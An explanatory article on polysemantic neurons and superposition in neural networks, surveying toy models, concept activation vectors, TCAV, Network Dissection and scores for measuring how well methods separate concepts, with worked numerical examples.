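# Methods for separating polysemantic features in neural network activations

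## Polysemantic neurons and why networks have them

A polysemantic neuron is a unit in a trained neural network that responds to several unrelated things. Such neurons are an obstacle for interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a network computes by examining its internal parts. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024), if every neuron were monosemantic, responding to only one concept, explaining a network would be no harder than describing each neuron and its connections. Few trained networks are like this, and researchers have developed several methods for separating the concepts that a single neuron responds to.

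A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using learned weights, and outputs a new list. Each entry in the output list is a neuron, and the whole list for a given input is the layer's activation vector. In a convolutional network, a common design for images, a layer applies the same weights at every position in the image, so each neuron has one value per position and is called a channel. A language model has an activation vector for each token, which is a word or part of one.

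An activation vector is a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A direction in that space is an arrow of length one. A direction along an axis represents a single neuron, while a direction between axes represents a weighted combination of several neurons. The dot product measures how far an activation vector points along a direction, and is calculated by multiplying their corresponding entries and adding the products. Two directions are orthogonal when their dot product is zero, which means that activity along one does not change the measurement along the other.

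Researchers usually find out what a neuron responds to by running a large dataset through the network and looking at what the inputs that activate the neuron most, called its top-activating examples, have in common. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts a finding by Dreyer and colleagues that neuron 1929 in the penultimate layer of ResNet50, an image classifier, responds strongly to pictures of lipstick and to pictures of wild boars. It is hard to name one concept that covers both. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) quotes another case from Olah and colleagues, a neuron that responds to two types of animal faces and also to car bodies, and notes that Hinton was already discussing neurons with several meanings in 1981.

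A coherent pattern among a neuron's top-activating examples is weak evidence that the neuron represents anything in particular. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues, who found such patterns for random directions about as often as for trained neurons.

### An observation and its explanations

Polysemanticity is the observation that a single neuron responds to unrelated things, such as lipstick and boars. Superposition is one explanation for it, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons, along directions that are not orthogonal. People often use the two terms interchangeably. In this literature, a feature is a property of the input that the network itself represents. A concept is a property that a researcher's method tries to tie to a neuron or a direction, and ideally it coincides with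 a feature.

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. In a layer with two neurons and only two features, A and B, each neuron is monosemantic if A lies along the first axis and B along the second. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees turns A into (0.71, 0.71) and B into (−0.71, 0.71), so each neuron's value depends on both features. The two directions are still orthogonal and no information is lost, so rotating them back makes each neuron monosemantic again. Shi and colleagues use this case to argue that a definition of superposition should refer to the angles between feature directions, not to neurons. They also require that some decoder can recover the value of each feature to within a set tolerance, since directions that overlap too much for recovery store nothing useful.

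Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that in some layers, features have no reason to align with the neuron axes. If a layer has no nonlinearity, one can rotate its activation vectors, undo the rotation in the next layer's weights, and get exactly the same outputs, so individual neurons have little meaning there. Most layers that people study apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, typically the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. This gives the layer a "privileged basis", which encourages features to align with neurons but does not guarantee that they will.

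### Three features on two neurons

Suppose now that the layer has two neurons and three features to store, A, B and C. Two neurons allow only two orthogonal directions, so at least two of the features must overlap. The most even arrangement puts the features 120 degrees apart, say at 30, 150 and 270 degrees from the first neuron's axis. Each feature's weight on the first neuron is then the cosine of its angle, and its weight on the second is the sine. To recover a feature, the decoder takes the dot product of the activation vector with that feature's direction and applies a ReLU.

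| Features active, at strength 1 | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Recovered A | Recovered B | Recovered C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.87 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second neuron has a value of 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and −1 for C. It responds equally to two unrelated features, so someone looking at its top-activating examples would see both lipstick and boars. Rotating the triangle changes the values but cannot fix this, because at any angle each neuron responds to at least two of the three features.

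When A is active alone, its own reading is 1, and the readings for B and C are −0.5 each. These two false readings are interference, caused by the overlap between the features' directions. The ReLU turns them into zeros here, so the decoder recovers all three features perfectly from two numbers. But when A and B are active together, each subtracts 0.5 from the other's reading, so both come out at half strength. When all three are active, the arrows cancel and the layer outputs the same vector as when none are active, so no decoder can tell the two inputs apart.

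Whether this arrangement reduces error depends on how often features appear together. Suppose each feature is independently present, at strength 1, in a fraction *p* of inputs. Exactly two are present with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*), and the squared errors then add up to 0.5. All three are present with probability *p*³, and the squared errors then add up to 3. The average error is therefore 1.5*p*² + 1.5*p*³. The alternative is to give A and B a neuron each, drop C, and always guess C's average, which gives an average error of *p*(1 − *p*). If each feature appears in one input out of a hundred, the triangle's average error is about 0.00015, roughly 65 times lower than the alternative's 0.0099. The triangle does better here because overlap causes errors only when features appear together, which is very rare, while dropping C causes an error every time C appears. Once features appear in more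 than a third of inputs, the triangle does worse.

### What training finds

Elhage and colleagues used small networks and synthetic data to test whether training finds a good arrangement of feature directions. Each input *x* is a list of *n* features. Each feature is zero with probability *S*, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a shorter list of *m* numbers, *h* = *Wx*, and then computes a reconstruction of the original, *x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*). The columns of *W* are the feature directions, and *b* is a learned constant for each feature. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance.

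"Toy Models of Superposition" describes an experiment with 20 features of decreasing importance and 5 hidden dimensions. Without a ReLU, the network always kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. With a ReLU, it did the same when features were dense. As features became sparser, it began to store extra ones along overlapping directions, first in opposite pairs that shared a dimension and later in other shapes. One of these was a triangle, in which each of the three features occupies two thirds of a dimension by the paper's measure.

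Their explanation of why sparsity matters uses the same arithmetic as the triangle. They split the error by how many features are active at once. As sparsity rises, inputs with one active feature or none account for most of the total. When one feature is active, negative interference adds no error because the ReLU removes it. A negative *b* also removes small positive interference, but it slightly shrinks the real signals.

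The hidden layer in that model has no privileged basis, so its overlapping directions reveal little about individual neurons. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues put a ReLU on the hidden layer too, with 10 features and 5 neurons. They trained 1,000 copies at each sparsity level and examined the one with the lowest error. The neurons were monosemantic when the features were dense. As the features became sparser, the networks first had a mix of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons, then mostly polysemantic ones. This demonstrates that a shortage of neurons can produce polysemantic ones, in a setting where the experimenters know the true features. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much carries over to real networks.

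Importance, as well as sparsity, affects which features share a dimension. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) analyses a related toy model mathematically. As Shi and colleagues summarise the result, the most important features each get their own dimension, the least important get none, and those in the middle may share. Features can share only if their kurtosis is above 3, the value for a bell curve. Kurtosis measures how much of a quantity's variation comes from rare, large values, so sparse features tend to have high kurtosis.

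Co-occurrence matters too. When Elhage and colleagues trained toy models on features that never appeared together, those features tended to interfere with each other, while features that always appeared together got orthogonal directions if there was room. This may explain why real neurons respond to such unrelated things. One guess about neuron 1929 is that it responds to both lipstick and wild boars because they rarely appear in the same photograph, so the overlap does little harm.

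### Overlap by chance

Networks can have polysemantic neurons even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman et al., 2024) calls this incidental polysemanticity and traces it to a network's random initial weights. By chance, each feature starts out slightly better matched to one neuron than to the others. If training favours sparse activations, for example through a penalty on their total size, it strengthens the best match and weakens the rest until only that neuron represents the feature. Two features that start with the same best match can therefore end up on the same neuron.

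One can estimate how often this happens. With *n* features and *m* neurons, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of features, and each pair has a 1/*m* chance of starting on the same neuron. About half of these collisions last. If both features push the neuron's value up, each activates the other's output, and training moves one of them off the neuron. If they push in opposite directions, the ReLU on the output zeroes the resulting interference, so training doesn't separate them. That gives roughly *n*²/(4*m*) polysemantic neurons. For 256 features, the formula predicts 64 in a layer of 256 neurons and 4 in a layer of 4,096. The toy networks that Lecomte and colleagues trained across this range followed it fairly closely. However, their training inputs contained only one feature at a time, which removes the main penalty for sharing a neuron. Fewer collisions would probably survive if features sometimes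 occurred together.

Bereska and Gavves list noise during training as another possible cause of polysemanticity. Dropout, for instance, switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step, so the network does better if it spreads each feature over several neurons. Neurons that carry parts of many features are polysemantic.

According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a real network comes from each cause. Superposition is the most common working hypothesis, and the toy models make it plausible. The cause matters when choosing a method to separate the features. If the features are orthogonal but not aligned with the neurons, the right rotation separates them all. If there are more features than neurons, no rotation can separate them all, and a method has to find more directions than the layer has neurons.

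### Where a neuron's value comes from

So far the evidence about a neuron has been its value on different inputs. That value has a history, and the history can distinguish inputs that the value itself cannot. Before the nonlinearity, a neuron's value is a sum,

*z* = *b* + *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ,

where *a*₁ to *a*ₙ are the outputs of the units in the preceding layer, *w*₁ to *w*ₙ are the weights on the connections from them, and *b* is a constant. Adding up the terms throws away the information about which of them were large. The contribution vector keeps it. For one neuron and one input, it is the list (*w*₁*a*₁, *w*₂*a*₂, …, *w*ₙ*a*ₙ).

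In a hypothetical example, a neuron receives connections from four units that respond to glossy surfaces, red, fur and snouts, with weights 1, 0.5, 1 and 2, and *b* is zero. A photo of a lipstick produces upstream values (2, 2, 0, 0), so the contributions are (2, 1, 0, 0) and total 3. A photo of a boar produces (0, 0, 1, 1), so the contributions are (0, 0, 1, 2) and also total 3. The neuron's value is the same for both photos, but the contribution vectors have no nonzero entry in common, so any reasonable procedure would put them in different groups. In a convolutional network, the sum also runs over a small window of image positions. Adding the products within the window separately for each upstream channel gives one number per channel.

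*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines a circuit as a set of features linked by weights. The contribution vector shows the last step of whichever circuit drove the neuron on a given input. It separates two concepts only if they reach the neuron through different upstream units, which they may not, since those units may be polysemantic too. Superposition also leaves traces in the weights, called "interference weights". *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes them as a central problem in going from explaining a network's behaviour on one example to explaining its circuits in general.

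### What a separation method has to choose

Separating a polysemantic neuron requires deciding what counts as a concept. One option is to use the class labels of the training data, so that "lipstick" is a concept because the dataset has a category for it. Another is to accept any regularity found among the inputs and name it afterwards. This choice affects how many neurons count as polysemantic. A neuron that responds to both senses of "bank" is polysemantic if concepts are meanings but monosemantic if they are words. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) applied standard scores to language models, using inputs that contained words with several senses. For neurons flagged as polysemantic, about 57% of the pairs of activating inputs shared a word form.

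A method can group examples by comparing the inputs themselves, the layer's activation vectors, or the contribution vectors of a single neuron, and these comparisons may produce different groups. For example, two boar photos, one taken in snow and one in a forest, might look very different but still activate the neuron through the same upstream units.

Finally, methods differ in whether they change the network. Sorting a neuron's inputs into groups leaves the network unchanged, so it cannot reduce accuracy. A researcher can instead replace the neuron with several new ones, or pass the activation vector through a sparse autoencoder, a small added network that re-expresses the vector in a larger, learned set of directions. Both approaches provide parts that the researcher can switch off and study one at a time. But if the replacement changes the network's outputs, the researcher is partly studying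 the replacement rather than the original network.

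## Concepts defined by human labels

A researcher who already knows which concepts to look for can test where a network represents them. They can take these concepts from the training data's class labels, such as "lipstick" and "wild boar" in ImageNet, the photo collection behind many image classifiers. Or they can use examples that people have annotated separately, by collecting striped images in a folder or by drawing a segmentation mask, which marks the pixels that belong to an object or material. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) defines a concept as a notion that natural language can describe, such as "ear" or "fluffy ear", whether or not the network has an output for it.

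### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers fit to the activation vectors of one layer, leaving the network itself unchanged. As O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) recount in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, Alain and Bengio fitted one to each layer of a network to predict the class labels. For an activation vector *a*, the probe computes a score for each class *k*,

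*s*ₖ = *w*ₖ · *a* + *b*ₖ,

where *w*ₖ holds one weight per neuron and *b*ₖ is a constant. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Fitting adjusts the weights until the correct class tends to get a high probability. Dividing *w*ₖ by its length then gives a direction for class *k*. A neuron that responds to both lipstick and boars can have a positive weight in both directions, as long as the weights on other neurons tell the two classes apart.

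A probe's accuracy on new inputs measures how well a linear readout can recover the class from that layer. It does not show that the network uses this information, since later layers may ignore it. The network's final layer is also a linear readout, and the network does use it. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes a method that uses the final layer to relate class labels to separately annotated concepts. The method fits directions *c*₁ to *c*ₘ to the concepts, then approximates the final layer's weights for each class *k* as a sum, *w*ₖ ≈ *α*₁*c*₁ + … + *α*ₘ*c*ₘ, in which only a few coefficients are nonzero and none are negative.

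### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, let the user define a concept by collecting examples of it. To study stripes, the user gathers striped images (30 were enough in some of their experiments) and random images as counterexamples. The user then runs both sets through the network, records the activation vectors *a* at one layer, and fits a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The classifier's boundary is *v* · *a* + *b* = 0, and the concept activation vector (CAV) is *v*, the unit normal to that boundary pointing towards the striped examples.

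A second step, testing with CAVs (TCAV), measures whether the concept affects a prediction. Let *h*(*a*) be the network's score for a class such as zebra, before the softmax, as a function of the layer's activation vector. Its gradient, ∇*h*(*a*), lists how fast the score rises as each neuron's value increases. The sensitivity of the zebra score to stripes on an image *x* is

*S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*a*) · *v*,

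the rate at which the score rises when the activation vector moves slightly in the direction of stripes. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra images for which *S*(*x*) is positive. If 80 zebra images out of 100 have positive sensitivity, the score is 0.8. A score near 0.5 means that stripes have no consistent effect.

Because even a random set of images produces a CAV, Kim and colleagues tested whether each one was meaningful. They refitted it against typically 500 different sets of random images and kept it only if the average TCAV score differed significantly from 0.5. By this test, stripes mattered for classifying zebras and red for classifying fire engines in two widely used image classifiers, although neither network had an output for stripes or red.

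They also tested the method on networks for which they roughly knew the right answer. They trained these networks on captioned pictures of objects, varying the noise so that some networks relied on the object and others on the caption. According to Yeh and colleagues, 50 people then tried to identify which one a network relied on. Only 52% succeeded using saliency maps, which highlight influential pixels, whereas people using TCAV scores almost always got it right.

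### A direction from two averages

One can find a direction without fitting a classifier by subtracting the counterexamples' average activation vector from the examples' average. Suppose a layer has two neurons and produces the values below for nine photos.

| Photo | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Score, lipstick minus boars | Score, lipstick minus rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipstick | 5 | 3 | 1.41 | 5.69 |
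| Lipstick | 4 | 2 | 1.41 | 4.43 |
| Lipstick | 3 | 1 | 1.41 | 3.16 |
| Boar | 4 | 4 | 0 | 5.06 |
| Boar | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3.79 |
| Boar | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2.53 |
| Empty room | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Empty room | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.26 |
| Empty room | 1 | 2 | −0.71 | 1.58 |

Neuron 1 responds to both lipstick and boars with overlapping values, so it doesn't separate them, and neither does neuron 2. The average lipstick photo is at (4, 2) and the average boar photo is at (3, 3), so the difference is (1, −1), or (0.71, −0.71) after scaling to length one. The dot product with this direction is 1.41 for every lipstick photo and 0 for every boar photo.

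If the empty rooms, whose average is (1, 1), replace the boars as counterexamples, the difference becomes (3, 1), or (0.95, 0.32) after scaling. This direction separates lipstick from rooms, but it gives boars nearly the same scores as lipstick. A support vector machine, the classifier that leaves the widest gap between two groups, does no better with these counterexamples. The normal to its boundary is (1, 0), which is the direction of neuron 1.

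The choice also affects TCAV. If the network's boar score rises by 1 for each unit of activation in either neuron, its sensitivity to the first lipstick direction is 0. Its sensitivity to the second is 1.26 on every photo, which gives a TCAV score of 1, and a user would conclude that lipstick makes the network more likely to classify a photo as a boar.

### Matching neurons to masks

Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, tests individual neurons instead of fitting a direction. It relies on Broden, a collection of images in which people have annotated colours, textures, materials, objects, parts of objects and scenes, many of them pixel by pixel. For each channel, the procedure finds a threshold that the channel exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the dataset. It then enlarges the channel's grid of values to the size of the image and marks the pixels above the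 threshold. With *M*(*x*) for the marked pixels in image *x* and *L*(*x*) for the pixels that people annotated with a concept, the score is

IoU = Σ |*M*(*x*) ∩ *L*(*x*)| / Σ |*M*(*x*) ∪ *L*(*x*)|,

where both sums run over all the images. This "intersection over union" is 1 for a perfect match and 0 when the regions never overlap. Bau and colleagues counted a channel as a detector for its best-scoring concept if the score was above 0.04.

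That rule can hide polysemanticity. Suppose a channel's marked region covers 500 pixels of lipstick and 500 of boar, and each concept's mask covers 1,000 pixels in total. The region shares 500 pixels with each mask, out of a union of 1,500, so both concepts score 0.33, far above the cutoff. Listing only the best match would give the channel one name. Inspecting the runners-up would reveal the mixture, but only if the annotators had included both concepts. Net2Vec, a later method by Fong and Vedaldi, fits a weight to every channel so that their weighted sum predicts the mask. The weights define a direction, as a CAV does, and Lee and colleagues report that such weighted combinations capture concepts better than single channels do.

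### Training neurons to match concepts

Chen, Bei and Rudin took a different approach in 2020 with concept whitening, which changes the network so that chosen neurons line up with given concepts. Yeh and colleagues describe it as a replacement for batch normalisation, a standard step that rescales each neuron's values. The new module first subtracts the average activation vector *μ* and multiplies by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. This is whitening, and it makes the neurons uncorrelated, each with a variance of one. Rotating whitened data keeps it whitened, so the module is free to choose a rotation *Q*:

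*z* = *Q*ᵀ Σ^(−1/2) (*a* − *μ*).

Most training steps improve the network's classification as usual. At intervals, the procedure adjusts *Q*, keeping its columns orthogonal, so that examples of the first concept have a high average value on the first axis, examples of the second concept on the second axis, and so on.

Like any rotation, this one cannot separate more features than the layer has neurons. Whitening also makes the axes uncorrelated across the data, so it is poorly suited to concepts that usually occur together. Because the method requires training, it cannot explain an existing network without changing it.

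Another design, the concept bottleneck model, trains one neuron per labelled concept and makes its prediction from those neurons. Lee and colleagues describe a recurring problem called leakage, in which the concept neurons also learn to carry other information that improves accuracy. Training a neuron on a concept's label therefore does not ensure that the neuron represents only that concept.

### What people decide in advance

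All of these methods start from a list of concepts, and they can only find what is on it. Yeh and colleagues describe a way to check whether a list is sufficient. For each input, one computes the dot product of the activation vector with every concept direction. One then trains a second model to make the original network's predictions from these numbers alone. The completeness score is

(accuracy from the concept scores − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the original network − accuracy of guessing).

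If guessing is right 10% of the time, the network 90% and the second model 70%, completeness is 0.75. Leaving out one concept can greatly lower the score. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a model whose output depends on whether an odd number of its inputs are switched on. Completeness is 1 when every input is on the list, but it drops to 0 if any one is removed, because the remaining inputs give no information about whether the total is odd or even. A low score can prompt the user to add concepts, but it doesn't show which ones are missing.

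People also decide how finely to divide the concepts. A dermatology dataset may label streaks in a skin lesion as regular, irregular or absent, and a CAV for "irregular streaks" inherits that division even if the network separates streaks differently. A network can also group the same categories differently from people. WordNet, the dictionary-like database behind ImageNet's labels, groups animals by zoology, but when Lee and colleagues clustered the concept vectors in the last layer of an image classifier, ResNet10, the groups reflected the backgrounds against which the animals typically appear.

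The choice of counterexamples is the least visible decision. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) fitted CAVs for clinical concepts in a network that detects melanoma. With random images as counterexamples, the classifiers were right only 50–65% of the time, little better than guessing. With the same network and concept examples, accuracy rose to 60–75% when the counterexamples were images that experts had labelled as lacking the concept. The second set of CAVs also has a narrower meaning. For example, the CAV for streaks contrasts them with the absence of streaks instead of with skin lesions in general.

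Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, call the choice of counterexamples "rather arbitrary" and argue that earlier work had largely overlooked it. To illustrate the worst case, they searched for a direction that would make the sensitivities of chosen image classes positive or negative as they wished, and in a small image classifier they could move the TCAV scores this way. Typical users don't search for misleading directions as an attacker would, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much ordinary choices change the results. In an earlier study closer to ordinary use, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that CAVs for the same concept could point in quite different directions when they came from different datasets.

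### Fitted directions that respond to several things

O'Mahony and colleagues object that concept vectors are likely to be polysemantic because they combine polysemantic neurons. The nine photos show that this isn't always so, since both neurons respond to boars but their contributions cancel in the direction (0.71, −0.71). Cancellation requires enough neurons, however. In the triangle of three features on two neurons, no direction responds to only one feature, so no choice of counterexamples can produce such a direction.

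Kim and colleagues used a CAV for "CEO" to sort pictures of stripes, and the three closest matches were pinstripes, probably because the CEOs in the example photos wore suits and ties. They presented this as a way to reveal biases in the examples. It also means that a CAV's label can be an incomplete description of what the CAV responds to.

Nicolson and colleagues tested this directly, using generated images of simple shapes. They trained three networks on datasets that differed only in how red was associated with triangles. When any shape could be red, the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive similarity. When triangles were the only red shapes, the two vectors became slightly similar, and when red and triangles always occurred together, they pointed in almost the same direction. In the second network, "red" got a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", although colour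 was irrelevant to that class. The network classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles correctly, so Nicolson and colleagues think it unlikely that it was using red. The vector for "red" also pointed partly away from those for blue and green, since a shape has only one colour.

A concept activation vector (CAV) can also mix a concept with its location, because a CAV for a convolutional layer has a separate weight for each channel at each image position. When Nicolson and colleagues collected examples with stripes only on the left, the resulting CAV represented stripes on the left.

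Most replies to the objection involve choosing the comparison more carefully. Kim and colleagues expected related concepts to have overlapping vectors, and proposed "relative" CAVs, which use other concepts as counterexamples, such as dots and mesh for stripes. Nicolson and colleagues advise users to compare the CAVs of related concepts and to remember that a high score may come from a related concept rather than the one being tested. Neither remedy helps much if two properties always occur together in the training data, because the network may not represent them separately.

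Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, blame the fitting procedure instead. A classifier is fitted to predict the label from the activations. They suggest finding the pattern that best predicts the activations from the label, which for two groups is the difference between their averages. Suppose that a band-aid in a photo raises neuron 1 by 2 and doesn't affect neuron 2, while brighter light raises both neurons equally. Photos without a band-aid might be at (0, 0), (2, 2) and (4, 4), and photos with one at (2, 0), (4, 2) and (6, 4). The difference between the averages is (2, 0), which is exactly the effect of the band-aid. A classifier would learn the direction (1, −1), because subtracting neuron 2 cancels the lighting and separates the groups perfectly. This direction detects band-aids better, but it is 45 degrees away from the change that a band-aid causes.

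Pahde and colleagues compared the difference of averages with classifier weights on images they had altered so that they knew the true direction, for example by adding timestamps to pictures of skin lesions. Across all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an image classifier, and on three datasets, the difference of averages was closer to the true direction, while classifier weights separated the examples better. They also retrained the network to ignore the timestamp's direction. The share of the prediction that an attribution method traced to the timestamp fell from 62% to 26% with the difference of averages, but only to 55% with the weights of a support vector machine. In a second network, ResNet18, the share barely changed with either method. Pahde and colleagues still recommend classifier weights for deciding whether a concept is present in an image.

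Separating mixed concepts is partly that kind of task, and averages can fail at it. If the boars and the empty rooms in the table are both used as counterexamples, their combined average is (2, 2). Subtracting this from the lipstick average gives (2, 0), which is neuron 1 again. A support vector machine trained on the same nine photos finds the direction (0.8, −0.6), along which every lipstick photo scores at least 1.8 and every other photo scores at most 0.8.

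### Whether the results repeat

Repeating the analysis will not fix a CAV that mixes red with triangles. Random variation is a separate problem, which Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) measured more precisely in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*. They held the concept examples fixed and varied the random counterexamples, in networks for images, text, tables, and images with text. The variance of the CAV fell roughly in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of counterexamples, so doubling the counterexamples roughly halves the variance.

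The direction also varies with the choice of concept examples. For a difference of averages, Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues derive the covariance Σ₁/*n*₁ + Σ₂/*n*₂, where the first term comes from the counterexamples and the second from the concept examples. Random images are easy to collect, so users can make the first term very small by using many of them as counterexamples. The second term depends on the concept set, which is often small. Wenkmann and Garreau put a typical Broden concept at about 50 examples. A different set of 50 striped images would give a somewhat different direction, no matter how many random images were used.

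TCAV scores are less stable than the vectors. In most of Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments, the variance of the scores stopped falling as *N* grew. They attribute this to images whose sensitivity is close to zero. The score counts only signs, so a tiny change in the CAV can flip how such an image is counted. The effect is greatest when everything after the chosen layer is linear, because the gradient is then the same for every image and the whole score can jump between 0 and 1. To stabilize the scores, they recommend splitting the random images into several moderately sized sets, fitting a CAV to each and averaging the TCAV scores. They recommend fitting a single CAV to all the images, using the difference of averages, when the goal is a stable direction.

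Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, dispute Wenkmann and Garreau's advice to split, because each CAV then comes from fewer images and is noisier. They use all the images for one CAV and replace the yes-or-no count with the average of Φ(*αS*(*x*)), where *S*(*x*) is the sensitivity. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1, and *α* sets its steepness. With *α* = 10, a sensitivity of 0.01 counts as 0.54 and one of −0.01 as 0.46, while the original score counts them as 1 and 0. Assuming normally distributed sensitivities, they derive a value of *α* that gives the same expected score as splitting and averaging, with no greater variance. The advice to split therefore applies to users who keep the original yes-or-no score.

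## How the separation of concepts is measured

Researchers can check a method that fits a direction to labelled examples by counting how many new examples it classifies correctly. When a method splits a neuron without labels, they need another way to tell whether the resulting units (neurons, parts of neurons or directions) are purer than the original neuron. Each measure defines a concept differently. Most score the similarity of the images that activate a unit. Others test whether a single name predicts the unit's activation, or rely on a judge's assessment of the images.

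### Distances between images

Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, take the 100 top-activating images of a neuron and crop each one to the part that the neuron responds to. They run the crops through CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. CLIP turns each crop into an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for images with similar content. After a method has sorted the crops into clusters, they compute two averages from the distances *D*ᵢⱼ between embeddings:

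*ρ*(intra) = average of *D*ᵢⱼ over pairs in the same cluster,

*ρ*(inter) = average of *D*ᵢⱼ over pairs in different clusters.

A good separation has a low *ρ*(intra) and a high *ρ*(inter). On this measure, a concept is a group of images that CLIP places close together.

Suppose four crops activate a neuron equally. Two show lipsticks and have embeddings (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and two show boars and have embeddings (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8). If a method puts the lipsticks in one cluster and the boars in the other, *ρ*(intra) is 0.63 and *ρ*(inter) is 1.38.

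Dreyer and colleagues also use the gap between the two averages to search for polysemantic neurons. To do this, they cluster the CLIP embeddings themselves with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of a fixed number of centres, here two. K-means produces two clusters even when the data has no natural division. For example, it splits four evenly spaced points on a line, at 0, 1, 2 and 3, into two pairs with an intra-cluster average of 1 and an inter-cluster average of 2. The size of the gap is therefore useful for ranking neurons, but a positive gap doesn't show that a neuron is polysemantic. This is less of a problem when the clusters aren't derived from CLIP embeddings, because random clusters would have about equal averages.

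Two related scores use cosine similarity, the dot product of two embeddings after scaling each to length one. Clarity is the average cosine similarity between all pairs of a unit's top-activating examples, which is 0.27 for the four crops. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) defines polysemanticity by adding up the embeddings in each cluster and subtracting the clarity of these sums from one. The lipstick embeddings add up to (1.8, 0.6) and the boar embeddings to (−0.6, 1.8). These sums are orthogonal, so their clarity is 0 and the neuron's polysemanticity is 1. An alternative score, based on how much clarity rises within each cluster, did worse in the paper's user study.

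*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) adapts the clarity and polysemanticity scores, using 30 example images per unit, CLIP embeddings and two k-means clusters. Because the number of clusters is fixed, a single outlier can dominate the polysemanticity score. If 29 images have identical embeddings and the last is orthogonal to them, k-means puts the last image in its own cluster, and polysemanticity is 1 even though clarity is still 0.93.

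### Coherence weighted by activation

Choosing a fixed number of top examples is awkward because some units respond to many more images than others. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, instead use a large set of images and weight each one by how strongly it activates the unit. They rescale the unit's activations to run from 0 to 1, giving a weight *w*ᵢ for each image, and take the cosine similarity *s*ᵢⱼ of each pair of images from a separate network, usually DINOv2. The monosemanticity score is the weighted average

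MS = Σ *w*ᵢ*w*ⱼ*s*ᵢⱼ / Σ *w*ᵢ*w*ⱼ,

where both sums run over all pairs of different images. The formula printed in their paper divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. A unit that responded at full strength to 10 identical images out of 1,000, and to nothing else, would then score only 0.00009. Since Pach and colleagues call the score a weighted average and report values up to 1, they presumably divided by the weights in practice.

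The coherence score (C-Score) of Bağcı and colleagues uses the same weighted average, but only over the unit's 100 top-activating images. It also embeds the images with the network under study instead of an outside network. Each image's embedding is the network's activation vector, taken before any splitting, at the position where the unit is most active. Images therefore count as sharing a concept to the extent that the network represents them similarly.

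The four crops show how the weights affect the result. The lipsticks keep a weight of 1 while the weight of the boars varies.

| Weight of each boar | Coherence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 0.57 |
| 0 | 0.80 |

Splitting the neuron into a lipstick unit and a boar unit would raise coherence from 0.27 to 0.80 for each unit. But coherence also rises to 0.57 when the neuron still responds to both and only its response to boars weakens.

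Pach and colleagues compared their score with human judgments. They showed participants two sets of highly activating images and asked which set was more focused on one thing, collecting three answers to each of 1,000 questions. The majority answer matched the score 79% of the time. Agreement was 93.5% when the two scores differed by 0.8 to 0.9, but only 55.7%, close to chance, when they differed by less than 0.1. The 79% figure applies when all differences from 0 to 0.9 are equally common. Agreement would be lower if most real comparisons are between units with similar scores.

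The result of a comparison also depends on which units are included. Pach and colleagues compare layers by their highest-scoring units, and a layer with 64 times as many units has many more chances to contain a very high score. A unit that responds only to two nearly identical photos can score close to 1. The C-Score averages over units but leaves out those that never activate, so a method isn't penalised for producing dead units.

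### What top examples leave out

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a neuron's effect comes from its top-activating images. They set each neuron in ResNet-50 to zero in turn and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss changed on every image in the ImageNet validation set. On average, the top 100 images accounted for 1.5% of a neuron's total effect. That is over seven times their share of the images, so strong activations matter more, but the 90% of images with the weakest activations still accounted for 69%.

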